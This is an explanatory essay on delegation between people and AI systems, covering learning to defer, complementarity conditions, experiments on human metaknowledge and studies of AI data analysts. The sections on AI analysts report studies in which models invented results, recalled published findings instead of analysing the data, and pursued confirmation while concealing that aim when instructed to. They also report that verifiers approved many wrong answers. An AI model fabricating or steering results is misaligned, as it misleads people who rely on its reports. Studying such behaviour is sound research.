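Mozannar and Sontag turned this into a practical training method. They treat "pass to the expert" as one more possible answer. Each training case comes with the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training raises the score of the correct answer and, if the expert was right, the score of passing too. In use, the system chooses the option with the highest score. They prove that the best possible solution under this training method gives each case to the system or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right.

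The system learns to answer and to pass cases to the expert at the same time, which matters when the model is too simple to do well on every case. Suppose the cases fall into two groups and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple model trained on its own would be fitted to both groups and might fit neither. If it also learns to pass, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit only the smaller one. The retrained sales AI improved in the same way because it no longer had to fit the unusual questions.

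Most of this research assumes that the expert's reliability is constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared about 83 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 72 percent in the late morning. Their system tracks whether the expert's recent answers were right and passes the expert fewer cases when they are doing badly. It outperformed standard methods on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts in these tests were simulated, although their accuracy on the everyday images followed the records of real annotators.

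Saketos and colleagues address another problem, which is that a system can learn whether an answer was right only by sending the case to an expert. If it overestimates the accuracy of some kind of answer early on, it may stop sending such answers for review and never detect the mistake. Their method therefore assumes the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the evidence so far, so the system consults experts often at first and less often as evidence accumulates. To measure confidence, it can have the language model answer the same question several times and count how many answers agree.

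It's not clear how much of this carries over to the sales manager. Learning to defer needs many similar cases with known answers and a record of how the person did on them. Radiology departments can assemble such records. A few times a year, the manager may ask why western sales fell, and she may never learn the true reason. A system could still pass her any question that depends on stock levels it can't see, but somebody would have to write that rule by hand.

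### Conditions for beating both

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that a manager cannot, in general, safely follow whoever is more confident. Their proof covers yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability, meaning that 70 percent of the cases to which it gives a 70 percent chance of "yes" turn out to be "yes". If a fixed rule chooses an answer using only these probabilities and is guaranteed never to do worse than the *less* accurate party, it must in effect always follow the same party. Averaging the probabilities or following the more confident party can beat both parties in some settings, but does worse than both in others.

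Even when an AI's probabilities are calibrated, a manager may not know when to overrule it, because the probabilities are accurate only on average. Suppose the AI gives "yes" a 90 percent chance in 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. The manager leans toward "no" in ten of the 100. Those ten might be exactly the AI's ten errors, in which case she should overrule it every time, or they might all be cases where it is right. The AI's 90 percent is consistent with both possibilities, so to tell them apart she needs to know how often the AI is right *when she disagrees with it*.

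The theorem makes an exception when a calibrated party is completely certain, with a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because the other can then safely defer to it. So one party could make the decisions while the other only corrects obvious mistakes. Peng and colleagues also find that combining predictions is known to work under two conditions, when the parties' errors are independent or when there is data on how the two perform together. Nobody can guarantee that a person's errors and an AI's are independent. The split of the 100 questions relied on performance data, since it assumed that the manager knew both parties' accuracy on each kind of question.

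Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give exact conditions for synergy. Their rules can use details of the case as well as the two answers, so the theorem of Peng and colleagues doesn't apply to them. The question must again have two possible answers, and the person and the AI each give one before somebody makes a final decision. If the final decision always follows them when they agree, synergy requires two things:

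- When the decision sides with the person against the AI, the person is right more than half the time.
- When it sides with the AI against the person, the AI is right more than half the time.

Together these conditions are necessary and sufficient. The proof is mostly counting. If the person and the AI's shared answer always stands when they agree, the combination's lead over the AI is the number of AI errors the person corrects minus the number of correct AI answers the person overturns. If the AI is more accurate overall, meeting the first condition guarantees the second. Campagner and colleagues also give a general version for cases where the final decision sometimes overrules both parties when they agree. The gains from correcting each party must then exceed the net loss from those overrulings.

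If the manager's errors on the 100 questions are unrelated to the AI's, and she overrules it whenever they disagree, on average she corrects 14.8 of its errors and spoils 16.8 of its right answers, so she scores two points less than the AI. If she overrules it only on the unusual questions, she corrects 8.4 errors and spoils 2.4 right answers, which gives the six-point gain of the perfect split.

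Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven sets of clinical data and found synergy in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But their counts fit better with clinicians overruling the AI too often, or in the wrong cases. In all four sets, clinicians kept a wrong answer when the AI was right far more often than they gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. In one of these sets, a study of knee scans, radiologists kept their own answer over the AI's 440 times and were right 202 times (46 percent).

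The manager could keep the same kind of count, noting each time she overrules the system. She could record whether she was right only for questions whose answers she eventually learns. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) likewise defines complementarity by comparing errors on cases with known answers, and a manager doesn't know the answer while she is still deciding.

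## How well people choose what to hand over

To get 86 of the 100 questions right, the sales manager had to know which ones she would answer better than the AI. That takes metaknowledge, the ability to tell which of one's own answers are right. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) tested whether ordinary people have enough metaknowledge to share work with an AI, and found that they mostly don't. The AI was an image classifier from the 2010s, so its accuracy is only of historical interest, but the results about how people judge themselves are probably much less dated.

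### Labelling 100 images

In the first experiment, 449 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled the same 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. Each photograph came with ten possible labels, and each right answer earned 5 cents. One group could also press a button to pass the photograph to the AI, and they knew how accurate it was overall. They didn't see the AI's answer, but they got the 5 cents if it was right.

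People working alone got 71.7 percent right, and the AI alone got 77.0 percent. People who could delegate got 74.0 percent. Their improvement over working alone is small enough that it could be chance, and they would have done better by delegating every time.

Letting the AI choose worked far better. For each image, the classifier gave every label a score that estimates the probability that the label is right. On average, these estimates were good, since its top scores averaged 0.769 and it got 77 of the 100 images right. The AI kept an image if its top score was at least 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise passed it to a person. Under this rule, the AI and a person together got 87.0 percent right. Only three of the 146 pairs scored lower than the AI alone.

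In this condition, the 146 participants labelled all 100 images without help, and the researchers later applied the rule to combine their answers with the AI's. The 87.0 percent is therefore a calculation that assumes people would label an image the same way if they knew an AI had passed it to them. The exact threshold mattered little, since values between 0.65 and 0.81 all gave more than 84 percent.

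Dividing the images perfectly between the person and the AI would have scored 89.9 percent, because both were wrong on the rest. The AI could have corrected about 18 of the average person's 28 mistakes, but people who could delegate gained only a little over two images. The AI had less to gain from delegating, since people could have corrected about 13 of its 23 mistakes, but it gained ten by using the threshold rule.

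People went wrong with the hardest images, which they handed over about as often as moderately hard ones. Fügener and colleagues measured the difficulty of each image by how many of the people working alone had labelled it correctly. Among the 59 easier images, which at least 70 percent got right, people handed over the harder ones more often. The fitted delegation rate rises from about 2 percent for an image that everyone could label to about 18 percent for one that 70 percent could label. Among the 41 harder images, the rate stays close to 18 percent, whether most people could label the image or hardly anyone could.

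### Teaching people the rule

A second experiment tested whether people had simply lacked a good rule for delegating. In it, 453 people also rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated as it liked, a second was advised to hand over every image rated below 4, and for a third the software handed over those images automatically.

| Group | Images handed over | Right answers |
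| --- | --- | --- |
| Own choice | 13.1% | 74.8% |
| Rule explained | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Rule enforced | 33.5% | 77.5% |

The rule more than doubled delegation but raised accuracy by only two or three points. Only the people who were made to follow the rule did detectably better than those who chose freely, and even they did no better than the AI alone.

When people in the first group kept an image, they were more likely to be right if they felt more certain. They were right 43 percent of the time at a certainty rating of 1, 52 percent at 2, 68 percent at 3 and 87 percent at 4. But the ratings hardly distinguished one hard image from another. By the fitted line, an image that 20 percent of people could label got an average rating of about 2.8, and one that 60 percent could label got about 2.9. One possible reason is that someone who doesn't know that two breeds of dog look alike has no reason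 to feel unsure. Because the average ratings combine many people's answers, they can't show whether the few who recognised a hard image knew that they had.

The rule itself also has a weakness, because it compares a person's certainty about one image with the AI's average accuracy over all 100. Suppose the answers people kept under the enforced rule were 87 percent right, as they were at a rating of 4 in the first group. Then the AI must have been right on only about 59 percent of the images it received, presumably because images that are hard for people are often hard for the AI too. Someone with a 68 percent chance of being right might do better to keep such an image.

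### Metaknowledge or distrust

Fügener and colleagues blame poor metaknowledge for these results, not dislike of the AI. Their main evidence is that people acted consistently on their judgments of which images were hard for them, even though those judgments were poor. In all three groups, people handed over the images they felt least sure of, and they delegated much more once they were advised to.

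This is convincing as the main explanation, but people also seem to have been somewhat reluctant to hand over images. Those who chose for themselves handed over only 13 percent, although they knew the AI's accuracy and, judging by the other groups, felt less than fully certain about a third of the images. Where a rating below 4 triggered an automatic handover, people gave higher ratings than elsewhere, possibly to keep the images.

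Psychologists have studied such reluctance for decades. Fügener and colleagues summarise 2015 work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on "algorithm aversion", which found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes lost more confidence in it than in a human who made mistakes at the same task, even if the algorithm was more accurate. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's on several prediction tasks, and called this "algorithm appreciation". The two findings are compatible because the first is about how people react to errors they have seen.

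Whether people prefer or avoid AI seems to depend on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines more than 160 studies and concludes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. MIT Sloan gives forecasting a product's sales as one example. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion (−0.21 standard deviations) that varied a lot with context. Aversion can also appear in one measure but not another. In an experiment from *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human, but agreed with both equally often.

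The sales manager would therefore probably be happy to let an AI forecast western sales. But her preference depends on how capable she thinks the AI is. If she misjudges that, she can hand over the wrong questions even if she has no aversion to using AI.

Feedback made little difference in a third experiment by Fügener and colleagues, who showed people in one group their own answer, the AI's answer and the right answer after every image. That group scored 54.4 percent, against 53.4 percent without feedback, and both groups delegated about 12 percent of the images. Scores were much lower than in the earlier experiments. The researchers attribute this to careless work during the pandemic, so they could have missed a small benefit.

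Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, had more success with a memory task. Participants predicted how well they would remember some instructions and then learned how well they had done. After only five rounds, they judged their memory more accurately and made better choices about when to use reminders. Predicting without feedback didn't help. However, participants only had to correct their estimate of their memory overall. The image task requires people to judge each case separately, and someone who knows she is right 72 percent of the time still doesn't know which of her answers are right.

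### When the AI hands work to people

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, gave people images that an AI had selected for them. The 196 participants each sorted 20 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The AI used a form of learning to defer, in which one model labelled the image and a second, trained on other people's earlier answers, predicted whether a person would label it correctly. The image went to a person if the second model was more confident than the first.

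People alone got 67.1 percent of a random sample of images right, the AI alone got 75.8 percent, and the two together got 80.0 percent. On the images the AI handed to people, they were right 84.5 percent of the time, while the AI would have been right on only 60 percent. These figures imply that the AI handed over about one image in six. Another group, who didn't know that an AI had chosen their images, did about equally well on the same kind of images (83.7 percent). This supports the assumption behind the 87.0 percent in the earlier experiment.

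Hemmer and colleagues also found that people who received images selected by the AI were more satisfied and more confident in their ability, and argue that this confidence improved their performance. A simpler explanation is that the AI gave them images that people find easy. Participants answered the questions about confidence after the task, so doing well may have made them confident.

An AI can choose cases well even when it is bad at the task. In a fourth experiment, Fügener and colleagues reduced the resolution of their images, and the AI's accuracy fell to 54 percent, compared with 48 percent for people. When the AI passed images to people using the best threshold, which the researchers found afterwards, its score rose by nine percentage points. People who could delegate to the AI handed over only 7.6 percent of the images, and their score rose by about three points.

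A language model may not choose this well, because its decision to hand over a question can depend on the wording of its reasoning as well as on its chances of being right. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes a game in which models either answer a question or delegate it. Their choices tracked a measure of their underlying uncertainty better than their reported confidence did. The reported confidence depended more on superficial signs of difficulty. *Nudgeability* (2026) tests what happens when researchers insert a sentence into a model's reasoning before it decides whether to hand a question to a tool. A neutral sentence, expressing neither confidence nor doubt, moved the delegation rate by less than three percentage points in 14 of the 18 experiments, but in an extreme case it lowered one model's rate on one set of questions by 31.4 points. An analytics system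 that asks the manager for help only when its own estimate of uncertainty is high may therefore not ask at the right times.

### From images to analysis

Labelling a photograph is very different from explaining a fall in sales. The image workers spent about 35 seconds on each picture, including the time for instructions, and had little at stake, whereas the manager can take an afternoon and phone a retailer. She also knows her trade, but this may help less than expected. Fügener and colleagues cite research in which training barely improved metaknowledge, and in one case experts may have had less of it than beginners. They accept that specialised work could strengthen or weaken their findings.

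She doesn't need good metaknowledge for much of the analysis. She can't write the queries and knows it, so she loses no accuracy by handing them over. The risk is greater where she wrongly believes she understands something. For instance, she may be sure what "sales" means and never ask whether the system counted orders or shipments. That would resemble the hard images that felt easy, and it could be worse in analysis because she may not notice that there was anything to decide. This is an inference from image-labelling experiments, which didn't test it on managers.

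The image workers also had to keep or hand over each case whole, whereas an analysis can be divided between a person and an AI. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) studied 21 chess club players who shared each turn with an AI. The player decided whether to choose the type of piece or the move itself, and the AI chose the other. Players mostly kept the same role from turn to turn. In interviews, they said their choice depended on how good the AI seemed, which half of the turn was harder and how much they wanted to steer the game. Many felt that choosing the piece gave them more control. Similarly, the manager might keep the framing of a question and delegate the queries. Players made worse moves after switching roles, but a difficult position could have caused both the switch and the worse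 move.

### Beliefs about the AI

Even someone with perfect metaknowledge would delegate badly if she misjudged the system. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gave 240 people ten tasks of each of three kinds: checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. They could answer or delegate each one. The "AI" was scripted to be right on 30 percent of the grammar questions, 60 percent of the trips and 90 percent of the pictures. After each answer, people saw whether it was right and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

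People learned from these results, but slowly. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 70 percent of the time, and believes this as firmly as if she had seen it get seven out of ten answers right. If its next answer is wrong, the count becomes seven out of 11, so she should lower her estimate to about 64 percent. Participants moved about half as far as this kind of calculation required, which here would mean stopping at 67 percent. The researchers had worked out how firmly people held their beliefs by asking what they would think after one more right or wrong answer. In effect, people changed their minds less than they had said they would.

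They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. If a person's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next was about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since people didn't know the script, and a system that is good at one thing may be good at another. But the habit is risky when a system's abilities are uneven. For example, a manager who has seen it write excellent emails may expect too much of its explanations.

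People delegated more when they thought the AI was accurate and less when they were confident in themselves. Going from no belief in the AI to complete belief multiplied the odds of delegating by nearly seven, and going from no self-confidence to complete self-confidence divided them by nearly five. The two effects were fairly similar in size, although the paper describes beliefs about the AI as the main driver.

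### Effort and expected savings

People also delegate to save effort, which can be sensible even if it makes them somewhat less accurate. Researchers can measure this trade-off by studying reminders. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, give the example of someone who remembers 55 percent of items unaided and all of them with reminders. If each item is worth 10 points from memory and 5 with a reminder, she should use her memory, which earns 5.5 points per item on average. If items with a reminder are worth 6 points, she should use reminders. *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024) models people as weighing the value of remembering against the limited memory capacity that items take up and the small physical effort that reminders require.

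In experiments of this kind, people consistently use more reminders than would earn them the most points. One reason is low confidence in their memory. In one experiment, confidence predicted how many reminders people set, even though it had no relation to how well they remembered. Another reason is that remembering is tiring, and Ngai and Gilbert cite evidence that paying people for good choices weakens the preference for reminders. The image workers, by contrast, seem to have delegated too little. People evidently have no fixed tendency to delegate too much or too little, and their beliefs about their own ability matter in both cases.

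With language models, people also overestimate the time they will save. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 people on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling mistake. When asked in advance, people said they would use AI for 33 percent of the tasks. A separate group with a chatbot beside the task used it for 47 percent. On average, people expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower, largely because they had to write a prompt.

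People assigned to use AI did report less mental effort than those working alone. Wrong and careless answers, which the researchers excluded before comparing times, were also about half as common with AI (2.3 percent against 4.7 percent), so someone who wanted to avoid mistakes might reasonably have used it. The chatbot was GPT-4o, which is now old, but typing a request would still take time with a better model.

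Reading the answer also takes time, and this matters more for analysis. In the same team's *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), people expected AI to save them more than two minutes on a logic puzzle, but they took nearly two minutes longer with it because the chatbot's long answers were hard to follow. A manager who expects a quick explanation of western sales may need most of the afternoon to understand it, or she may save time by not trying to.

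Delegation can also become a habit within minutes. In their third study, Yu and colleagues made some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone. Afterwards, when everyone could choose, the first group used AI for 44.5 percent of easy tasks and the second for 27.7 percent. The first group was also less inclined to think working alone was faster, although people who chose AI again took longer. The study didn't follow anyone beyond that session.

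People may delegate differently when they can see what it costs. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes research by Wang and Lee on 1.8 million prompts, in which users who could see the cost of their use gave the model more detailed guidance and left it less of the search for a solution. Managers whose companies pay a flat fee for an analytics system don't have this reason to think a problem through before asking.

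## The choices a system makes inside an analysis

To explain why western sales fell, the sales manager's system has to choose, for example, which customers to include and which quarters to compare. Two competent analysts could choose differently, find no mistake in each other's work, and still give her opposite advice. Researchers call this freedom analytic flexibility, and the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called it the "garden of forking paths".

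### Two choices that reverse the answer

Suppose the competitor offered its lower price to some western retailers but not to others. The company's sales to both groups, in thousands of dollars, might look like this:

| Western retailers | Same quarter last year | Quarter before | Last quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offered the competitor's lower price | 800 | 1,000 | 820 |
| One growing chain within that group | 100 | 200 | 200 |
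| All others | 1,900 | 2,000 | 1,900 |

Compared with the quarter before, sales fell by 18 percent among retailers offered the competitor's lower price and by 5 percent among the others, so that price looks like the cause. Compared with the same quarter a year earlier, sales to the first group rose by 2.5 percent and sales to the others didn't change. By this comparison, the lower price seems to have done no harm, and the quarter before looks unusually good, as it would if retailers had been stocking up. Analysts often use both comparisons. The first has a more recent baseline, and the second removes the effect of the season.

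The next choice, whether to include the growing chain, can reverse the answer again. The chain doubled its number of shops during the year and would have bought more whatever the competitor charged, so an analyst might reasonably leave it out. Without it, sales to retailers offered the lower price fell 11 percent over the year, from 700 to 620, and the price looks like the cause after all. But an analyst might just as reasonably keep the chain, because dropping a customer for having grown biases the result toward a decline.

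The arithmetic behind each of these answers is correct, but the manager would get only one of them, in a confidently worded paragraph with a chart, and might not notice that there were others.

Human analysts disagree in the same way. In a 2018 study, Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data on soccer referees and asked whether dark-skinned players were more likely to get red cards. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they were, and nine did not. In 2022, Breznau and colleagues reported that 73 teams with the same survey data disagreed even about whether immigration raises or lowers support for the welfare state. Such studies are rare because they take so much work. One in finance took 343 researchers about 27 years of combined labour.

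### Nearly 5,000 AI analyses

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, replaced the human teams with AI analysts, which are language models that write and run their own code to carry out a whole data analysis. They used three datasets, each with a hypothesis to test:

- The soccer data, with the original hypothesis about red cards.
- A randomized trial of programmers, with the hypothesis that AI help makes them slower.
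- American election surveys, with the hypothesis that people who watch more television news show a tighter link between their stated ideology and their policy positions.

Every AI analyst working on a dataset had to estimate the same quantity, such as the difference in the risk of a red card, so their disagreements couldn't come from answering different questions. They chose everything else themselves, then declared whether the hypothesis was supported.

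The researchers gave each of four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, all now old) five sets of instructions. The standard set was neutral. A negative set added that the hypothesis was probably false, and a positive set added that it was probably true. A confirmation-seeking set told the model to search exhaustively for the strongest defensible evidence in favour. The fifth and strongest set added that the model must do this by whatever means and must not mention the aim in its report. All five sets forbade inventing data.

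In early trials, some AI analysts confidently reported results they had made up, and others recalled the published soccer findings instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another AI, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit the full record of every run, including the code and its output. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67 percent) passed. The table gives the share that failed.

| Instructions | All four models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 Coder |
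| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Standard | 23% | 5% | 29% |
| Positive | 22% | 3% | 31% |
| Confirmation-seeking | 53% | 41% | 82% |
| Strongest confirmation-seeking | 57% | 48% | 84% |

A run in which the AI analyst invented its output or estimated the wrong quantity provides no evidence, and better models should produce fewer of these failures. But the analyses that passed also disagreed. On the election surveys, some estimates were positive and others negative. The analyses differed in how many variables they controlled for, which type of regression they used, how they calculated the margin of error and whether they combined different election years. A better model wouldn't necessarily remove this disagreement, because the data and the question don't determine which choice is right.

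The instructions had a large effect on the conclusions. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher with the strongest confirmation-seeking instructions than with the negative ones, by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 points on the programming trial. The audit narrowed the gap, mainly by removing the more aggressive analyses, but didn't close it. Merely telling the model that the hypothesis was probably true or false made a modest difference.

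Bertran and colleagues suggest that ordinary users do something similar when they phrase a request. If the manager mentions that she suspects the competitor's price, that should have little effect on the analysis. But she could influence it heavily by asking the system for evidence that a price cut would work and repeating the request until she gets some.

The 67 percent figure depends on the auditor's standards. One of the four AI analysts was the same model as the auditor and had the lowest overall failure rate, so the auditor may have judged work like its own less strictly. The auditor also missed some cases in which an AI analyst had confused the direction of its result. These cases made up less than 1 percent of runs, and the researchers corrected them with a simple program.

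### Opposite conclusions that pass review

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that stating a belief in an AI agent's prompt can be enough to steer the result of its analysis. They gave agents data on four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. Each agent received a short paragraph stating one side's belief and was told to analyse the data rigorously, but not to reach a particular result. It tried ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 to report.

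Agents with opposing beliefs reported systematically different results on all four questions. On the immigration question, the average gap between the two sides was 72 percent as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when the researchers scrambled the data to remove any relationship between immigration and attitudes to welfare, so the agents' results could differ in line with their beliefs even when there was no real effect in the data.

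An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of these 160 reports (86 percent). The researchers also had people with PhD-level training in statistics review 40 of the reports, with three reviewers for each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78 percent). The reviewers didn't know which belief the agent had held, or that it was an AI. Analyses on both sides of each question passed.

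Still, this doesn't show that the analyses were correct. The reviewers read a structured summary of each method, so they could have missed a mistake in the code. They also agreed with each other only modestly, and the AI reviewer matched the human majority on 28 of the 40. But the summaries were about as detailed as what the reader of a published paper gets, and probably more detailed than what the manager gets.

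The agents' records show how the gap arose. In the first round, the two sides got nearly the same results. They then tried increasingly different models, and at the end each tended to report a result that suited its belief. For example, two agents found a similar negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The agent with anti-immigration beliefs took it as evidence, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them.

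This may explain why beliefs mattered more here than in the study by Bertran and colleagues. An agent that must try 100 models has many more chances to favour one side than an agent that just carries out an analysis. The same would apply to an analytics system that revises its plan after every result, as the Databricks agent does.

### A few choices behind most of the spread

Knowing which choices matter most would help the manager. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents test six hypotheses on ten years of trading records for a fund that tracks the American stock market. The agents ran Anthropic's Claude Code on two models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. For three of the hypotheses, a single choice explained most of the variation between agents' estimates.

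The clearest case was whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6 percent. This choice explained 95 percent of the variation in their estimates. The same choice matters for the manager's company whenever prices change, since "sales" could mean dollars or units.

For the bid-ask spread (the gap between what buyers offer and what sellers ask), the main choice was whether to use raw figures or their logarithms, and it explained 88 percent of the variation. For the effect of trades on prices, the choice of measure explained 62 percent. But for the other three hypotheses, the most important choice explained only 14 to 21 percent, so fixing one definition could not have settled those disagreements.

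Human disagreements may be even harder to trace. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that in the study of 73 human teams, the choices researchers had identified explained only 2.6 percent of the variation. The difference could partly be because researchers have an agent's full code but often only a questionnaire from a human team.

The agents' choices also depended on the model they ran on. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the Sonnet agents used one family of measures and all the Opus agents used another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents running on OpenAI models, 34 counted volume in shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. A company's answer could therefore depend on which vendor's software it bought, without anyone there having chosen a definition.

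After other AIs reviewed their work in writing, 42 percent of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of their estimates stayed almost the same. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five highest-rated reports. When measuring volume, 87 percent of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars. They seem to have copied the reports without assessing which measure was better. Agreement between agents that have seen each other's work is therefore poor evidence that they are right.

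### Running many analyses and reporting them all

The standard remedy, called a multiverse analysis, is to run every reasonable version of an analysis and report the whole range of results. A specification curve is a chart that sorts those results by size and marks the choices behind each one. In the sales case, two comparison periods and two ways of treating the growing chain make four versions. Three point to the competitor's price, and the fourth, which compares sales with the year before and keeps the chain, doesn't. The manager would learn more from all four results than from any one of them, because she could see which combination of choices produces the exception.

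AI has made it affordable to run many versions of an analysis. Each one by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. After review, they kept 4,392 versions of the immigration analysis, and 71 percent of those gave a negative estimate. The choice of immigration measure affected the estimates most. Versions that used the number of immigrants living in a country tended strongly to give negative estimates, while those that used new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The middle 95 percent of all the results covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average margin of error in a single analysis, so someone who read just one report would have seen much less than half of the uncertainty.

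Miao and colleagues also propose the *m*-value, a measure of how unusual a reported result is among those from the acceptable analyses. They take the share of analyses with a result at least as high as the reported one and the share with a result at least as low, then double the smaller share. If 2 in 100 analyses found a price effect at least as large as the one in the manager's report, the *m*-value would be 0.04. The *m*-value is based on how results vary across analyses of the same data, unlike the more familiar *p*-value, which is based on how results would vary with new data under a single analysis.

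If the human teams' results on immigration had been typical of the agents' analyses, 5 percent would have had *m*-values below 0.05. In fact, 13.5 percent did, which Miao and colleagues attribute largely to selective reporting. That is plausible, but about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that the agents had never tried, and a careful team's result would also look extreme if its method was unusual. A low *m*-value is a reason to ask how someone arrived at a result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

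Gao and Xiao's version of the remedy searches for the alternatives systematically. One agent lists the possible choices, a second rejects the invalid ones before anyone has seen a result, a third runs the remaining combinations and a fourth checks the code. They applied this to ten published papers, at a median cost of $56 each. For eight of the ten, fewer than half of the acceptable versions supported the published conclusion with a statistically significant result in the same direction. Agreement on direction alone was much higher. Outsiders can't check these results because the papers are anonymous, and the ten were not a random sample.

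Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one human team from the soccer study and let them fill in whatever it left open. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unstated choices had made little difference to the result.

Three of the four versions blame the competitor's price, but that doesn't mean there is a 75 percent chance that it is to blame. An analyst could add ten more versions that all compare with the quarter before, and that share would rise without any new evidence. Gao and Xiao warn that their method counts every version once, however similar some are.

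All the versions can also share a mistake. Every one of Gao and Xiao's 150 agents fitted a trend line, although 58 percent of human teams on a similar task had calculated relative changes instead. The wording of the instructions may have encouraged this. *A Design Space for Data Agents* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry in a data-analysis contest. The entry used five rounds of voting to choose tables, but in two tasks a table in the reference solution received no votes. The manager has the same problem if the company's database contains nothing about the retailers' stock. A thousand analyses could then all point to the competitor's price without testing whether the warehouses were full.

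No one can be sure of having listed all the choices, either. Balaji and colleagues use the term "silent decisions" for choices that appear in the code but not in the written report. They also note that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 choices from their AI analysts' work, about a third didn't fit the categories Bertran's team had drawn up. A multiverse also needs a reliable way to reject bad versions, which AI reviewers don't yet provide. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one set-up in which an AI verifier approved 87 percent of the wrong answers it received from agents running on the strongest models.

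Even with a perfect multiverse analysis, the manager would still have to make a decision. The analysis might help her most by showing which fact to look for. In her case, the answer depends partly on whether the previous quarter was unusual, so she could phone two or three retailers and ask how much stock they had.

### How often AI analysts are right

Many small questions in an analysis have a known correct answer, such as how many orders the western retailers placed in May, though a broad question like "why did sales fall?" does not. Researchers test AI analysts on sets of these small questions, called benchmarks. In late 2026, the best scores ranged from about a third of the questions correct to nearly all of them, depending on the benchmark.

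XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* includes Spider 2.0-Snow, a set of 547 questions that a system has to turn into database queries. Sourati and colleagues ran seven models on KramaBench, whose 104 questions require a system to find and combine data from many untidy files. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) reports a test by the database company ClickHouse on 201 questions about its own data. For *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) simulated a food-delivery company with 81 million orders and set 210 tasks, such as forecasting costs, dividing a bonus budget and banning fraudulent accounts. They also looked up the top Spider score on September 24.

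| Benchmark | Best score | System | Reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 96.7% | Top leaderboard entry | September 2026 |
| KramaBench | 82% | Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 |
| ClickHouse's own questions | 76.6% | Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 |
| Argo-Bench | 34.8% | Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 |

The Spider score has risen from 23.8 percent when the test came out. Much of that progress is surely real, but the test's answer key is unreliable. An audit cited in *Argo-Bench*, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), found errors in 62.8 percent of the reference queries that Spider's makers had released. The people who wrote the queries had usually misread the data or how the database was organised. Systems that score above 90 percent may partly be reproducing the key's mistakes.

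Argo-Bench comes closest to the manager's situation, because it grades forecasts and decisions by what happens next in the simulation. One task gives the agent data up to April and asks it to forecast a figure for May. Repeating April's $1.44 million would miss by $1.41 million, so the agent has to discover the rule behind the number. Models often analysed the wrong quantity or pursued the wrong objective. The 34.8 percent counts only tasks that scored at least 95 points out of 100, and the best model averaged 59.5 points. Tomitsuka and colleagues work for TextQL, an analytics vendor with some interest in showing that older tests are too easy. On the other hand, their simulated database lacks the outdated or contradictory tables that real companies often have.

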